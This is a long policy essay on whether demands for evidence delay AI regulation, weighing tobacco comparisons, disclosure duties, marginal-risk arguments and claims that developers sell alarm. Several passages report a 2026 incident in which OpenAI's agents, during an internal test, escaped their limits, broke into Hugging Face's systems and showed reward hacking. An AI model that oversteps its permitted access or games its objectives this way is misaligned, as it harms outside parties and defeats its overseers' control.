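Much of the list depends on documents that people outside the company can read. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", for Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds. If a developer has to record its safety work, and courts and the public can examine the record, it has more to lose from careless work. Without such a duty, a company may face less legal risk if it writes nothing down. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe design flaws in emails.

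One objection is that 15 sets of requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork usually costs much less than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments and staged releases. But if the companies already do this work, a legal duty would cost them little and might not produce much new evidence. The duty is most useful where companies have not properly done what they promised, or have done it and kept the results to themselves. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed to reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a reason not to rely on promises.

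The burden would also fall on some of the wrong companies. Many proposals apply to any model whose training cost or computing power exceeds a set threshold. Bommasani and colleagues complained that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds in American and European rules, and asked for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues agree that such thresholds are poor proxies for risk, but think this matters much less for process rules. Wrongly requiring a developer to register a harmless model creates some paperwork, whereas wrongly banning the model deprives the public of it.

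Another objection is that documents lead to further regulation. A company that reports an incident gives legislators a reason to restrict it and lawyers a reason to sue. Casper and colleagues admit that "regulatory and liability creep" happens and can harm companies. But they say stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses. Hiscott adds that legislators would have to pass substantive rules separately, so process rules alone are unlikely to lead to overreach.

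These replies work better against the fear of new laws than against the fear of lawsuits. A court can use a company's own documents to hold it liable without any new law, and the 7D effect depends on companies knowing this. Casper and colleagues want developers to face this risk of liability because it gives them a reason to be careful. But a developer could fairly say that a "process" rule that adds to its legal risk does more than create paperwork. Secrecy can be expensive for companies too. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues lists costly and unnecessary litigation against the tobacco companies among the results of suppressing independent research.

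Some rules don't fit neatly into either category. SB 1047 would have required developers to write and follow their own safety plans, without dictating what the plans said. Writing a plan is a process requirement, but if the plan commits the developer to holding back a dangerous model, a law that enforces it also limits what the developer can release. Similarly, an independent assessment that the developer only has to publish produces evidence, but if a regulator can block the release of a model that fails, passing becomes a condition of sale. A legislator who accepts Casper and colleagues' argument still has to decide what should happen once developers hand over the documents.

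The disagreement with the seventeen researchers is also narrower than it looks. It is mostly about whether governments should require disclosure now or first study who should disclose what. The researchers asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and in the same document they favoured transparency about how developers build AI, reports of harm after release and perhaps a registry of capable models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge most of this in a footnote, but complain that the proposals gave regulators no particular role. They also find the document's four milestones, which include a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk, too vague to tell when they have been met.

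### Quotations and affiliations

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blanked out and ask readers to guess which came from the AI debate, to show how familiar the demand for evidence is. One is the cancer doctor's 1965 advice to Congress on smoking, and another is Fred Singer's 1990 case against climate action. The third comes from a 2024 letter by a group of representatives including Zoe Lofgren, who led the California Democrats opposing SB 1047. The signers concede that the risks might justify the bill's precautions, but add that "current evidence suggests otherwise". A reader who didn't know the answers would have trouble telling the three apart.

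The likeness is striking but proves little about motive, because someone who honestly thought the evidence weak would use much the same words. The doctor was speaking after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, whereas in 2024 nobody had seen an AI system help an amateur build a biological weapon. The 2024 letter also came from members of Congress, not from a developer with unpublished test results. Lofgren also had other reasons for opposing the bill. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", but also that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom, whom Casper and colleagues quote on the need for evidence, had also warned against waiting for a major catastrophe.

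Their finding about the seventeen researchers is more damaging. Five of them had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, but the document listed only their universities and research institutes. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux, had co-founded companies, among them World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks. In October 2024 the group added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the document expressed only their personal views, but didn't identify those authors or the companies.

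Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden". The ties could be found, but a legislator reading the document had no reason to look for them. Leaving them out of a policy document was a failure of disclosure. The omission doesn't show that the five held their views because of their companies, and it isn't evidence about the other twelve. Casper and colleagues thank two of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, for helpful discussions.

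### Deliberate strategy or side effect

Critics make a strong and a weak version of this charge. The strong version is that companies and their allies demand proof because they want to delay regulation. The weak version is that demanding proof causes delay whatever the motive, because companies control the evidence. Kehoe's standard of proof for leaded petrol fits the weak version even if he was sincere.

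To establish the strong charge, a critic has to show what people intended, as historians did using the tobacco companies' memos. The weak charge requires evidence that real hazards would often stay hidden and that the demand for proof delays rules.

Casper and colleagues' argument depends mostly on the weak charge. They warn readers not to jump to conclusions from quotations out of context, and say that those who call for evidence-based policy are a diverse group who often disagree. But they also write that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in polluting the evidence, and that calls for evidence are often a pretext for putting off decisions. They quote S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green had helped run his company's campaign of denial, so he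 was well placed to judge the motives of tobacco executives, but he had no special knowledge of anyone else's.

Later critics put the strong charge more bluntly. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) says AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public and likens them to other companies that lied to sell their products. In *The AI distraction playbook*, Mulgan (2026) blames the lack of regulation on "deliberate strategies of distraction". In his view, AI leaders have to tell investors that the technology will transform the world, but this makes it hard to argue that private companies should be left in charge of it. He thinks they get around this problem with seven moves: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. Feinting, for instance, means calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private.

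None of Mulgan's seven moves is a demand for proof. One of them, "amplify", is almost the reverse, because companies talk about human extinction so that journalists and politicians neglect present problems such as facial recognition. If he is right, the companies are delaying regulation by a different method from the one Casper and colleagues describe. His evidence is mainly public conduct, including the nearly 90 federal lobbyists that Alphabet and Meta each employ. This shows that the companies spend heavily on influence, but not whether they planned each move. A company might fund a university ethics centre to distract people, or because its managers thought it would do some good.

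Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, makes a charge closer to the original one by applying Proctor's "agnotology" to AI companies. *Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (Sengul-Jones, 2025) reports that she compared them with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries in an April 2025 lecture. More recently, she has argued that companies blur the difference between epistemic uncertainty, which more research could remove, and stochastic uncertainty, which nothing could remove, according to the abstract for Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026). They can then present their own secrecy as an unavoidable feature of a complicated technology.

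Someone who heard Nelson speak at another conference in 2026 gives examples in *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, including unpublished research and internal monitoring logs. Companies also tend to publish system cards on the day they release a model, which leaves outsiders no time to comment beforehand. People can read a log without understanding how neural networks work. But Nelson's epistemic category includes both answers that a company already has and answers that nobody has found yet, and only the first can be kept secret. A company that says it can't explain why its model gave a certain answer may be telling the truth.

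Nelson is also one of the seventeen researchers who signed the 2024 call for a "high evidentiary standard". She evidently saw no contradiction in both asking for good evidence and accusing companies of withholding it. Her signature is a good reason not to treat the call as an industry tactic, regardless of what some of its other signatories left out.

Even sympathetic writers see limits to the comparison with tobacco. Hiscott notes that some AI leaders, unlike cigarette companies, talk openly about the dangers of their products, though she allows that they may have selfish reasons. *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* calls the comparison "tempting and treacherous". Tobacco companies spread doubt after scientists knew enough to act, but people are arguing about AI while developers are still changing it.

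The writer in Transformer proposed a way to test whether a demand for evidence is sincere. People who demand evidence should say in advance what would change their minds and what should happen then. For example, if a model could take the place of an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to show that even a determined user couldn't get that advice. Those who refuse to name a trigger like this may only want to prevent regulation. Bommasani and colleagues pass part of this test because they proposed a "blueprint" that would match specific capabilities or harms to policy responses. But they left the blueprint for later and named no trigger themselves.

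## The defence: strong evidence guards against bad rules

In the 1990s the US government worried that encryption software would let criminals hide their messages from the police. It restricted exports of the software, proposed back doors that would let officials read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption came to protect online banking and shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, cites the episode as a warning against restricting a technology for harms that officials only expect.

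Most people who defend a high standard of evidence for AI rules fear a mistake of this kind. They disagree about what governments should do in the meantime, with positions ranging from compulsory disclosure to no new AI law at all. Developers hold much of the missing evidence, which weakens some of their arguments for a high standard more than others.

### Rules that governments could adopt now

In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen colleagues asked for a "high evidentiary standard". They thought a major law could do more harm than good if legislators didn't understand the risks it was meant to address. But they expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future, and wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with monitoring of real use. They also asked governments to fund research on risks ranging from scams and discrimination to biological weapons.

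On disclosure they were more cautious, and mostly asked for further study. In July 2025 all seventeen, with three new co-authors, published a firmer version in the journal *Science*, which listed their company ties and dropped the phrase "high evidentiary standard". They now recommended that governments require the major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, above all to the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens often discover harm. They also recommended that governments encourage testing before release, collect reports of harm afterwards, and legally protect outside researchers who act in good faith. At present, a researcher who tries to bypass a model's refusals usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and risks a ban or a lawsuit.

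The 2025 paper also warned that some groups, such as the tobacco and fossil fuel companies, had at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. It cited Casper and colleagues on the harm such policy can do.

Their position is less vulnerable to the problem of private evidence than any other version of the defence, because they would make the companies hand some of it over. Their next step is still doubtful. Like their 2024 blueprint, the "if-then" protocols they now favour would settle in advance what a government does if a danger appears. People who disagree about whether or when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do about it. But if only the developer tests for the danger, and nothing obliges it to report the result, a model could meet the trigger condition without the government knowing.

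Transformer pointed out that if legislators start work only after a model has crossed a threshold, and then take another 24 months, the law may come too late. It proposed requiring companies to write their own triggers now and holding them to those triggers, without prescribing what the triggers should be until the science improves.

### The marginal-risk argument

Lawmakers can catch some bad rules early by asking for evidence of marginal risk, the harm a technology adds to what is already possible. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. People could find similar instructions in a library, so the ban might have stopped few bombers while restricting a good deal of free speech. Congress eventually passed a narrower law against people who knowingly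 aid a crime.

The same question can show where a rule would do most good. A biological attack takes several steps, and an AI model may help with only some of them. Suppose an attacker has to find a workable method, obtain the materials and then do the laboratory work. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the chances of succeeding at each step after completing the ones before it, the attempt succeeds with probability $p_1 p_2 p_3$. The numbers below are invented.

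| Situation | Finding a method | Getting materials | Laboratory work | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Model helps to find a method | 60% | 10% | 5% | 0.30% |
| The same, and suppliers screen orders | 60% | 2% | 5% | 0.06% |
| Model also helps with laboratory work | 60% | 10% | 15% | 0.90% |
| The same, and suppliers screen orders | 60% | 2% | 15% | 0.18% |

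A model that helps only with the method triples the attacker's chance of success. Screening by suppliers would more than offset that increase, and would also hinder attackers who don't use AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan make this case for better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. A legislator who looked only at the AI company might miss the cheaper and more effective rule.

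But if the model also helps with the laboratory work, screening no longer brings the danger back to its original level. A regulator has to know how much the model helps at each step, and can't measure that well without the developer's cooperation. Asking for proof of marginal risk is reasonable when somebody independent can do the experiment. Otherwise the developer can prevent the proof from being produced by declining to cooperate. In 2024 the seventeen researchers left open what developers would have to share for such experiments. But the 2025 version calls on developers to measure the risk before release, and on outside testers to disclose who paid them, how much access they had and whether they were free to publish unfavourable results.

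The researchers use "marginal risk" to mean any added risk, but Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, defines it as a new class of risk that requires "a paradigmatic shift in policy", and gives the early internet worms as an example. Under his definition, a model that tripled the success rate of an old kind of attack might carry no marginal risk. The definition is also close to circular, since governments following it would change their approach only for risks that require them to change their approach. Casado says that leading academics have already proposed his position, but they proposed a weaker test and also called for transparency.

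### Forecasts of catastrophe

Some people who want strict rules cite estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan, one of the seventeen, argues separately with Kapoor that nobody has a sound way to produce such an estimate (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of many similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Giant asteroid impacts have no recent precedent either, but astronomers can estimate their risk by using reliable physics to extrapolate from records of thousands of smaller impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median was 3% for the AI experts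 and 0.38% for "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

It might seem sensible to trust whoever has the best record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. Imagine a forecaster F who always knows the true probability of an event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, G overstates the risk 10,000 times over. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is rare enough for G to get wrong, and G's score suffers very little even then. With a floor of $\epsilon$, the average gap between their scores is of the order of $\epsilon^2$ on a common logarithmic scale, while luck moves an average over $N$ forecasts by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. The gap stands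 out from the luck only when

$$N \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4},$$

which for a floor of 1% is about 100 million forecasts. The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and something like 100,000 forecasts would do. That is still far more than a person is likely to make.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use these estimates to justify limits on people's freedom, and that anyone who wants such limits bears the burden of defending the numbers. They are especially concerned about a ban on open-weight models, which would harm the researchers and small companies that rely on them. A government would have to use a guess to justify the ban to those people.

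*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends that governments work to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In a 2026 essay, its authors argue that restrictions on models would keep growing. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core techniques of AI are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable private ones, and perhaps license every release. The essay favours paying for better defences in hospitals, schools and power grids instead.

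Narayanan and Kapoor also said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked how they could know which way a restriction would move the risk if it is so hard to estimate. They promised to argue the point in a later essay. They also suggested policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The same reader replied that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

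Their argument about extinction barely depends on who holds the evidence, because no company has data on past extinctions. But it shouldn't be extended to events that developers can count, such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) going beyond what their instructions allow. A developer with thousands of test records could estimate how often this happens, much as an insurer estimates the rate of accidents. A regulator can't do this without access to those records, even with better forecasting theory. Resilience also depends on this information, since a hospital can prepare for a new kind of attack more easily if it knows what the latest models can do.

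Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more worried about AI. They accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and expect AI-assisted attacks to put poorly defended systems at real risk.

They published that essay in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. They call a rule more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They were thinking mainly of criminals who misuse a company's product, but at Hugging Face the developer's own agents did the damage. A law on how developers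 must confine agents during tests would now respond to harm that has occurred, and would burden the companies that run the tests. If Congress passed it in the ordinary way, it would not be extraordinary on any of the three grounds. A ban on open-weight models would still be extraordinary on the first two grounds.

### Keeping to existing law

Casado takes a harder line than the academics. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in AI companies, and he acknowledges the conflict in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024): "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He had campaigned forcefully against SB 1047 and said he would now prefer academics and technologists to inform policymakers.

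Casado argues that governments have spent decades learning how to regulate computer systems, and that the resulting rules already apply to AI. He says departing from them too early could lead to "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors, and could waste effort on dangers that never appear. Many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models have since been used for years with what he calls minimal effects on security threats. Others predicted that deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings, would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knew of no meaningful case.

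The deepfake example is better because anyone who makes a deepfake to influence voters has to show it to them, so outsiders can look for it. *At a glance* lists a study in which Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. By contrast, a criminal who uses a chatbot to improve malicious software leaves the clearest trace in the developer's logs. Casado could see that no AI-driven disaster had occurred, but not how often people were using the models for smaller crimes.

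He also asks for less evidence from his own side. His article does not measure the harm done by any AI rule. Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), in *The State of American AI Policy*, discuss executive orders that "chilled innovation" and complain that people wrongly compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons. Such harm may be real, but establishing it takes research, just as it does for the risks of AI.

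The Hugging Face break-in has since tested existing law. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used*, a16z argues that criminal, consumer protection and other laws should still apply when somebody uses AI to break them, and that agencies should have the resources to enforce them. Officials found powers they could use. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, who served a subpoena. An advocacy group also sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained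 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Casado was right that governments can do something without a new AI statute. But these inquiries followed an attack on another company, which reported it to the police. If agents had escaped their limits and damaged only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have known there was anything to investigate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote in September that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had needed OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. Existing law works best for harms that outsiders can already see, so it does little to produce the evidence that Casado wants governments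 to wait for.

Casado mainly objected to SB 1047 because it made developers liable, which he called a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. Senator Josh Hawley, who led the Senate hearing on the incident, considered liability a standard American doctrine: "if you break it, you pay for it." The two may be thinking of different cases. Holding a software company liable for what its own agents do during its own tests looks much more like ordinary responsibility than making it pay for a customer's crime, which would be a large change.

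### The reasoning against SB 1047

The eight members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, arguing that the science was immature, had a practical point. If nobody knows how to test reliably for a dangerous capability, a developer may spend heavily on a test that reveals little, and the public may treat a passing result as proof of safety.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He feared it would give the public a false sense of security. Dawn Song, one of the seventeen researchers, thought AI legislation was often rushed and failed to allow for side effects. By her count, American legislators had considered 120 federal proposals on AI and another 600 in the states within a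 year.

These objections conflict with Casado's fear of entrenched incumbents. A high threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, which a rich developer can absorb more easily. Lowering the threshold to cover small but dangerous models would put that cost on newcomers. Legislators can ease the conflict by choosing a better measure than size, but to do so they need to know which models are dangerous and why.

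Some of that knowledge doesn't exist yet. In 2024, for example, no company had a mature science of AI testing to disclose. But developers did have results from many models of different sizes, which would have helped to show whether size was a good guide to danger. The representatives' remark about the lack of evidence for mass casualties fairly described what the public knew. It was weaker as a claim about the models, because the representatives couldn't inspect the developers' unpublished tests. Their reasoning is a much stronger argument against setting strict technical requirements too early than for letting developers keep the results private.

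The worry that rules will aim at the wrong target has outlasted the bill. In July 2026, Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face break-in was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nguyen and colleagues think talk of "rogue" agents can hamper the investigations by drawing attention away from how OpenAI's managers designed and ran the test. If they are right, a law aimed at disobedient machines would miss the cause. Investigators can check this only by reading OpenAI's records of how it set up the test and who approved it.

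## The counter-charge: the companies are selling alarm

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of English, in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release the full version. In *GPT-2*, Shibuya (2022) quotes the company's reason, "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and recalls that it made people wonder how powerful the model must be. OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

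Some critics think that announcement was the start of a marketing campaign. They say the comparison between AI developers and tobacco companies is backwards, because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while AI developers advertise the danger of theirs. If alarm is good for business, a developer's warnings deserve no more trust than the tobacco industry's reassurances.

This objection weakens some versions of the tobacco comparison more than others. Guest accuses AI companies of misleading people to sell products, and a company can do that by exaggerating risks as well as by denying them. The objection is more of a problem for the claim that developers demand proof of harm to delay regulation, since a company that warns of catastrophe gives legislators a reason to act.

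### What a company could gain

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the counter-charge after OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he calls the disclosure part of the same messaging campaign as GPT-2. He argues that OpenAI openly calls its technology dangerous but wants people to conclude that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status".

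Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, focuses on investors. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) says that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic was preparing to go public. He doubts that the leading developers have a sustainable business, since they have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, are probably unprofitable and face cheaper Chinese competitors. A company in that position might well prefer investors to think about superintelligence rather than its finances.

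The timing fits Stoller's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which executives sounded more worried because their models had just broken into other companies. Stoller accepts that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened. Part of the panic he describes came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, an accusation unlikely to help sell either company. According to an editor's note on Stoller's essay, Sam Altman has since said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public now.

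Stoller's main complaint is that the companies are asking to set their own rules. A second Hindustan Times article argues that the companies present themselves as "the only adults in the room" by warning of danger, and that they mostly ask for regulation they can easily comply with. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, claimed that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

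Alarm may also draw attention away from present harms. Geoff Mulgan said talk of human extinction could do this with facial recognition, and the columnist Parmy Olson makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation whose members "sacrificed" themselves. Olson thinks this language distracts from the people at OpenAI who had seen warning signs months earlier and failed to act.

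Olson's example is only partly evidence against the companies, because Patel doesn't work for one. OpenAI's report gave a more mundane explanation that included "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described his rival's agents in language much like Patel's, calling them a "fanatically devoted collective".

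A reputation for being dangerous can also hurt a company's business. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* says it was unclear whether the government was acting on security grounds, out of dislike for the company, or both. Fortune (2026) reports a critic's complaint that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI.

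However, Fortune (2026) found that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large corporate customers, because steps it took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control. These customers were paying for caution, though, and a company can be known for caution without warning that its technology might end civilisation.

### Public Citizen's complaint

In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published an open letter about cyberattacks carried out by AI. They said there was a "limited window" to prepare, and asked governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI.

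JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called this hypocrisy "staggering and disgusting". Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that he accused the industry of fighting regulation for years and then crying for help with dangers it had helped create. He also thought the plan would enrich Silicon Valley without protecting the public from the way companies develop AI.

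Thickstun and Stoller suspect the companies of inflating the danger, but Branch's argument works even if the danger is as large as the companies say. He argues that if the danger justifies urgent public spending, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight of the companies. Evidence that the companies are sincere is a weaker answer to him than to Thickstun and Stoller, because a company can sincerely fear cyberattacks and still want taxpayers to pay to stop them.

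He overstates the case slightly by treating dozens of companies as one. Some had supported particular safety laws before August. But OpenAI has since admitted changing its mind about specific bills, and said it did so because its models had recently become much more capable.

### What the developers asked for and gave up

In June 2026 Amodei published an essay together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. That month Anthropic also called for the option of pausing AI development. Jack Clark, one of its founders, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026).

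OpenAI made its own appeal on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane wrote that frontier developers now "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace this private system. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* notes that the proposal closely resembles rules the European Union had just agreed to scale back.

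Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Altman endorsed "pacing the frontier" and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk backed Amodei as well, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected only the release of new capabilities to slow, not research.

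The companies also halted or delayed some of their own work. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

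### A premise that both sides share

Critics who compare AI with tobacco say that developers hide bad news, while Thickstun and Stoller say that they inflate it. Both accusations assume that a company controls evidence which outsiders cannot check. If it does, it can exaggerate or minimise, and may do both at once. OpenAI, for example, could exaggerate how clever its agents were while playing down how badly its staff had supervised them. Hutchins, a critic quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, accuses it of roughly this, saying that it ran its models recklessly and was then happy to use the result for marketing.

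A company could make AI look safer or more dangerous than it is without falsifying anything. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model passed on only the studies that made a danger look small, but passing on only the frightening ones could create false alarm in the same way. Amodei has written that the search for evidence of danger must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger", as Lawfare quotes him. Outsiders can't hold developers to that standard unless they can also see the tests that found no danger.

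The shared premise is weakest where someone outside the company has records. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own servers and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI explained its part, so OpenAI can't have invented the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author's fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the marketing theory "ridiculous" because OpenAI lost control of its models, its staff failed to notice for several days, and law enforcement became involved. Weiß (2026) agrees in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* and quotes a remark that some people will believe almost anything if it sounds cynical enough.

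Platformer concedes that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the gain outweighs the risk of owning a model that might attack other companies. OpenAI also had a more specific reason not to exaggerate. It had said in its safety policy that it would halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it had adequate safeguards, and the skills it described in July seemed to meet that definition. Thickstun's argument still holds as a claim about how OpenAI told the story. He doesn't deny that the models can hack, and says they are getting quite good at finding security flaws.

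The premise also leaves open what governments should do. Casado used the false alarm over GPT-2 to argue against new rules, while Stoller wants stronger control over the people who build and profit from AI. Someone who can't trust a company's warnings can't trust its reassurances either, and needs an independent check on both.

### Costly and cheap warnings

Without such a check, outsiders can ask whether a company would have issued the same warning if it didn't believe it. Suppose that an act, such as delaying a model, costs the company $C$ and brings publicity worth $G$. A company that believes the danger is real also expects the act to save it from harm worth $H$. A company that doesn't believe in the danger will act only if $G > C$, while a believer will act if $G + H > C$. The act therefore separates the two only when

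$$G < C < G + H.$$

If a step brings a company publicity worth more than the step costs, the company will take it whether or not it believes its own warnings. Suppose a regulator thinks a company is equally likely to believe its warnings or not. If 90% of believers and 80% of non-believers would take the step, seeing a company take it raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If just 10% of non-believers would take it, the chance rises to 90%.

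A promise can also be weak because the company can take it back, or because it takes effect only if rivals join in. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic said that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. Amodei's September plan had the second weakness. It committed Anthropic to only one of the three steps, admitting evaluators, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

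Even a large sacrifice shows only what a company believes. Its executives have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, so their belief deserves some weight, but they can be sincere and wrong.

By this test, OpenAI seems to sacrifice little by calling for mandatory rules. A blog post takes almost no effort, and the rules would burden OpenAI only if Congress passed them. They would also bind its main rivals, so it would lose little ground. Lehane named no federal bill that OpenAI would support. He did endorse four California bills, but the legislature had already passed them, and three put their main duties on independent assessors, AI auditors and companies that make synthetic DNA. The fourth, on chatbots for children, would restrict OpenAI's own products.

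OpenAI asked Congress to exempt start-ups and apply its proposed rules only to a "handful" of rich developers, which fits poorly with the claim that it wants rules that crush small competitors. The company's record on liability fits the counter-charge better. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit when people could sue developers over disasters, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Amodei, by contrast, says that AI laws should not weaken existing liability. OpenAI's September appeal would be more convincing if the company kept supporting a particular bill after legislators made it stricter.

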